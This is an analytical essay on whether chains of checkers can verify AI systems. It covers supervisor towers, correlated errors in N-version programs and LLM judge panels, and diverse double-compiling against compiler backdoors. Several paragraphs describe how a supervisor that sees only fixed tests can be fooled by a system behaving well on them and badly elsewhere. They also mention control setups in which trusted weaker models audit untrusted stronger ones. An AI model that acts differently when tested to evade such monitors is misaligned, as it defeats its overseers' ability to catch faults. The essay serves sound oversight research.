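Li and colleagues do not prove that people can supply what algorithms lack, although their paper's subtitle calls human judgment a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI. They note that certifying every system would require doing something uncomputable, and that showing a person can do this would take a separate argument. They argue for human judgment mainly on grounds of authority, since they hold that people or institutions must decide which goals a system should serve. They also warn that human checks may not work well, citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average,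 than the better of the two did alone.

### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy takes his regress, in which every verifier needs another verifier, partly from the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues. They point out that eventually "one runs out of agents who could check the proof". Yampolskiy adds that the last verifier is usually a person, whose inner workings nobody knows how to verify.

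This argument does not distinguish between checking the proof again and checking the person who checked it. If a colleague examines how well the previous reader checks proofs, someone may reasonably ask who has examined the colleague. But a colleague who rereads the proof adds evidence about the proof, even if nobody has certified either reader. If she finds a gap in line 12, she can show it to the others, so they do not have to rely on her reputation.

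Gumbau Mezquita gives a mathematical version of the regress for AI systems that rewrite their own code. He describes a tower in which each system supervises the one below. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches can be fooled, while an equally general one is as hard to certify as that system. Nothing certifies the supervisor at the top, however tall the tower is. He concludes that this limits proposals for "scalable oversight", in which people use AI systems to help supervise other, often stronger ones.

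His proof that weak supervisors can be fooled assumes that a supervisor sees a system's behaviour only on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. A system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others will pass, which is a real danger if the supervisor only runs a fixed set of tests. But a supervisor can also read the system's code. If a program doubles any whole number it receives, a checker can tell from the code that the output will be even for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, without running any tests. Choosing the tests at random also helps. If a system behaves badly on 1% of inputs and cannot recognize a test, the chance that 500 random tests all miss the problem is less than 1%.

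Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the claim that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises is also too strong. Freivalds's test, for example, checks a matrix product with far less arithmetic than computing the product takes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts something similar in discussing AI systems that must prove an action safe before taking it. He writes that the verifier stays fast, but the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

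His theorem about the tower also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that could break it. He argues that they must, because supervisors have to be able to compute anything computable. But an interpreter for an ordinary programming language can do that without changing its own code. The theorem does not apply to a checker that its developers leave unchanged.

The argument is more persuasive where checking an output is no easier than producing it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a move is legal, but nobody knows a short, general way to prove that a move is the best one. Judging whether a long plan will have harmful effects is more like proving that a move is best. Weaker supervisors may still help with such questions. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made it safer to use a stronger,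 untrusted model. This is evidence that supervision can reduce risk without the supervisor having to certify anything.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose Maya and Tom are proofreaders who each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both of them. But if Tom misses 60% of the errors that Maya misses, 6% get past both, even though he still catches 90% of errors overall.

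Engineers have used pairs of programs in a similar way. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Both systems in effect abstained when their programs disagreed, but this did not protect them if both programs made the same mistake.

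Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested how often this happens. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

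If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post on the experiment, *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can matter when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

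Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small problem and that several versions might still be more reliable than one. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though with independent failures the average would have been less than one. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average.

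Engineers also cannot establish by testing that two very reliable programs fail independently. If each program fails once in a million runs, independent failures would coincide once in a trillion runs, so checking this would take trillions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software on which lives depend.

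### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model grades another without an answer key, it marks any mistake they share as correct.

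Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that figure to 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

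The table compares majority votes with the best single model in each group. The sentence and story questions come from Kohli's study, and the legal questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Questions | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, set 1 | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, set 2 | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
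| Which explanation fits a story | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. Comparing the vote with the best single model is somewhat unfair, because identifying that model requires an answer key. Someone without one might reasonably prefer the panel to a model chosen at random. Kohli's sentence questions are sometimes ambiguous. The "correct" answer was the one that most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

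Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat, though shared errors reduce the benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation between different models' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models gained most from checkers outside their own family.

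### Compiling a compiler twice

A checker is usually a program that a compiler has translated from readable source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, pointed out in 1984 that inspecting source code does not show that the tools that compile it can be trusted.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose a team has a compiler's source code and an executable that someone made by compiling that source with the same compiler. The team wants to know whether the executable matches the source.

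1. They compile the source with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code probably differs from the copy's, but which should behave as the source describes.
2. They use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. They compare the result with the original copy, bit by bit.

If no one has secretly altered the copy, it and the new compiler do the same thing to any source code, so the two results should be identical. Otherwise, they should differ.

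The method works only if the unrelated compiler handles this source correctly and does not contain a matching alteration. Compiling the same source twice must also give the same output, and the team must be able to trust the computer and the program that compares the files. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the file. Even if the files match, this shows only that the copy corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source for mistakes or deliberate traps.

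The unrelated compiler can be slow, and it can have bugs as long as they do not affect this source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to alter both compilers in compatible ways, and the team can make this harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. The method cannot remove the need for trust, but the team no longer has to rely on a single tool.

### Where can the regress stop?

Yampolskiy is right that a chain of fallible checkers never produces certainty. He suggests that probabilistic checking can still provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". This is too optimistic when checkers share a blind spot. If they all miss the same 4% of errors, adding more of them won't catch those errors.

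People can stop checking at a trusted base without claiming that it is certainly correct. A small base helps because people can examine it closely, as they can with a proof-checking kernel of a few hundred lines. Adding a second, different kernel makes the base larger but not necessarily weaker. If a proof has to pass both kernels, a reader only has to trust that at least one of them would reject it if it were invalid. However, a fault in either kernel may block a valid proof.

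Variety has to be deliberate. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent this, rather than leave the differences to chance. For two kernels, that might mean using different programming languages and different methods of comparing expressions.

The base also has to be open to correction. The Lean developers could repair their kernel and recheck old proofs because someone had derived a contradiction that everyone could see. Without such a visible sign of error, people may keep trusting a faulty base for years.

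Value judgments often lack such a sign. An outside checker could confirm that Program A puts honesty before loyalty, but not that this is the right ranking. Li and colleagues accept that their framework cannot determine whether the standard people set for a system is legitimate, and leave that judgment to society.
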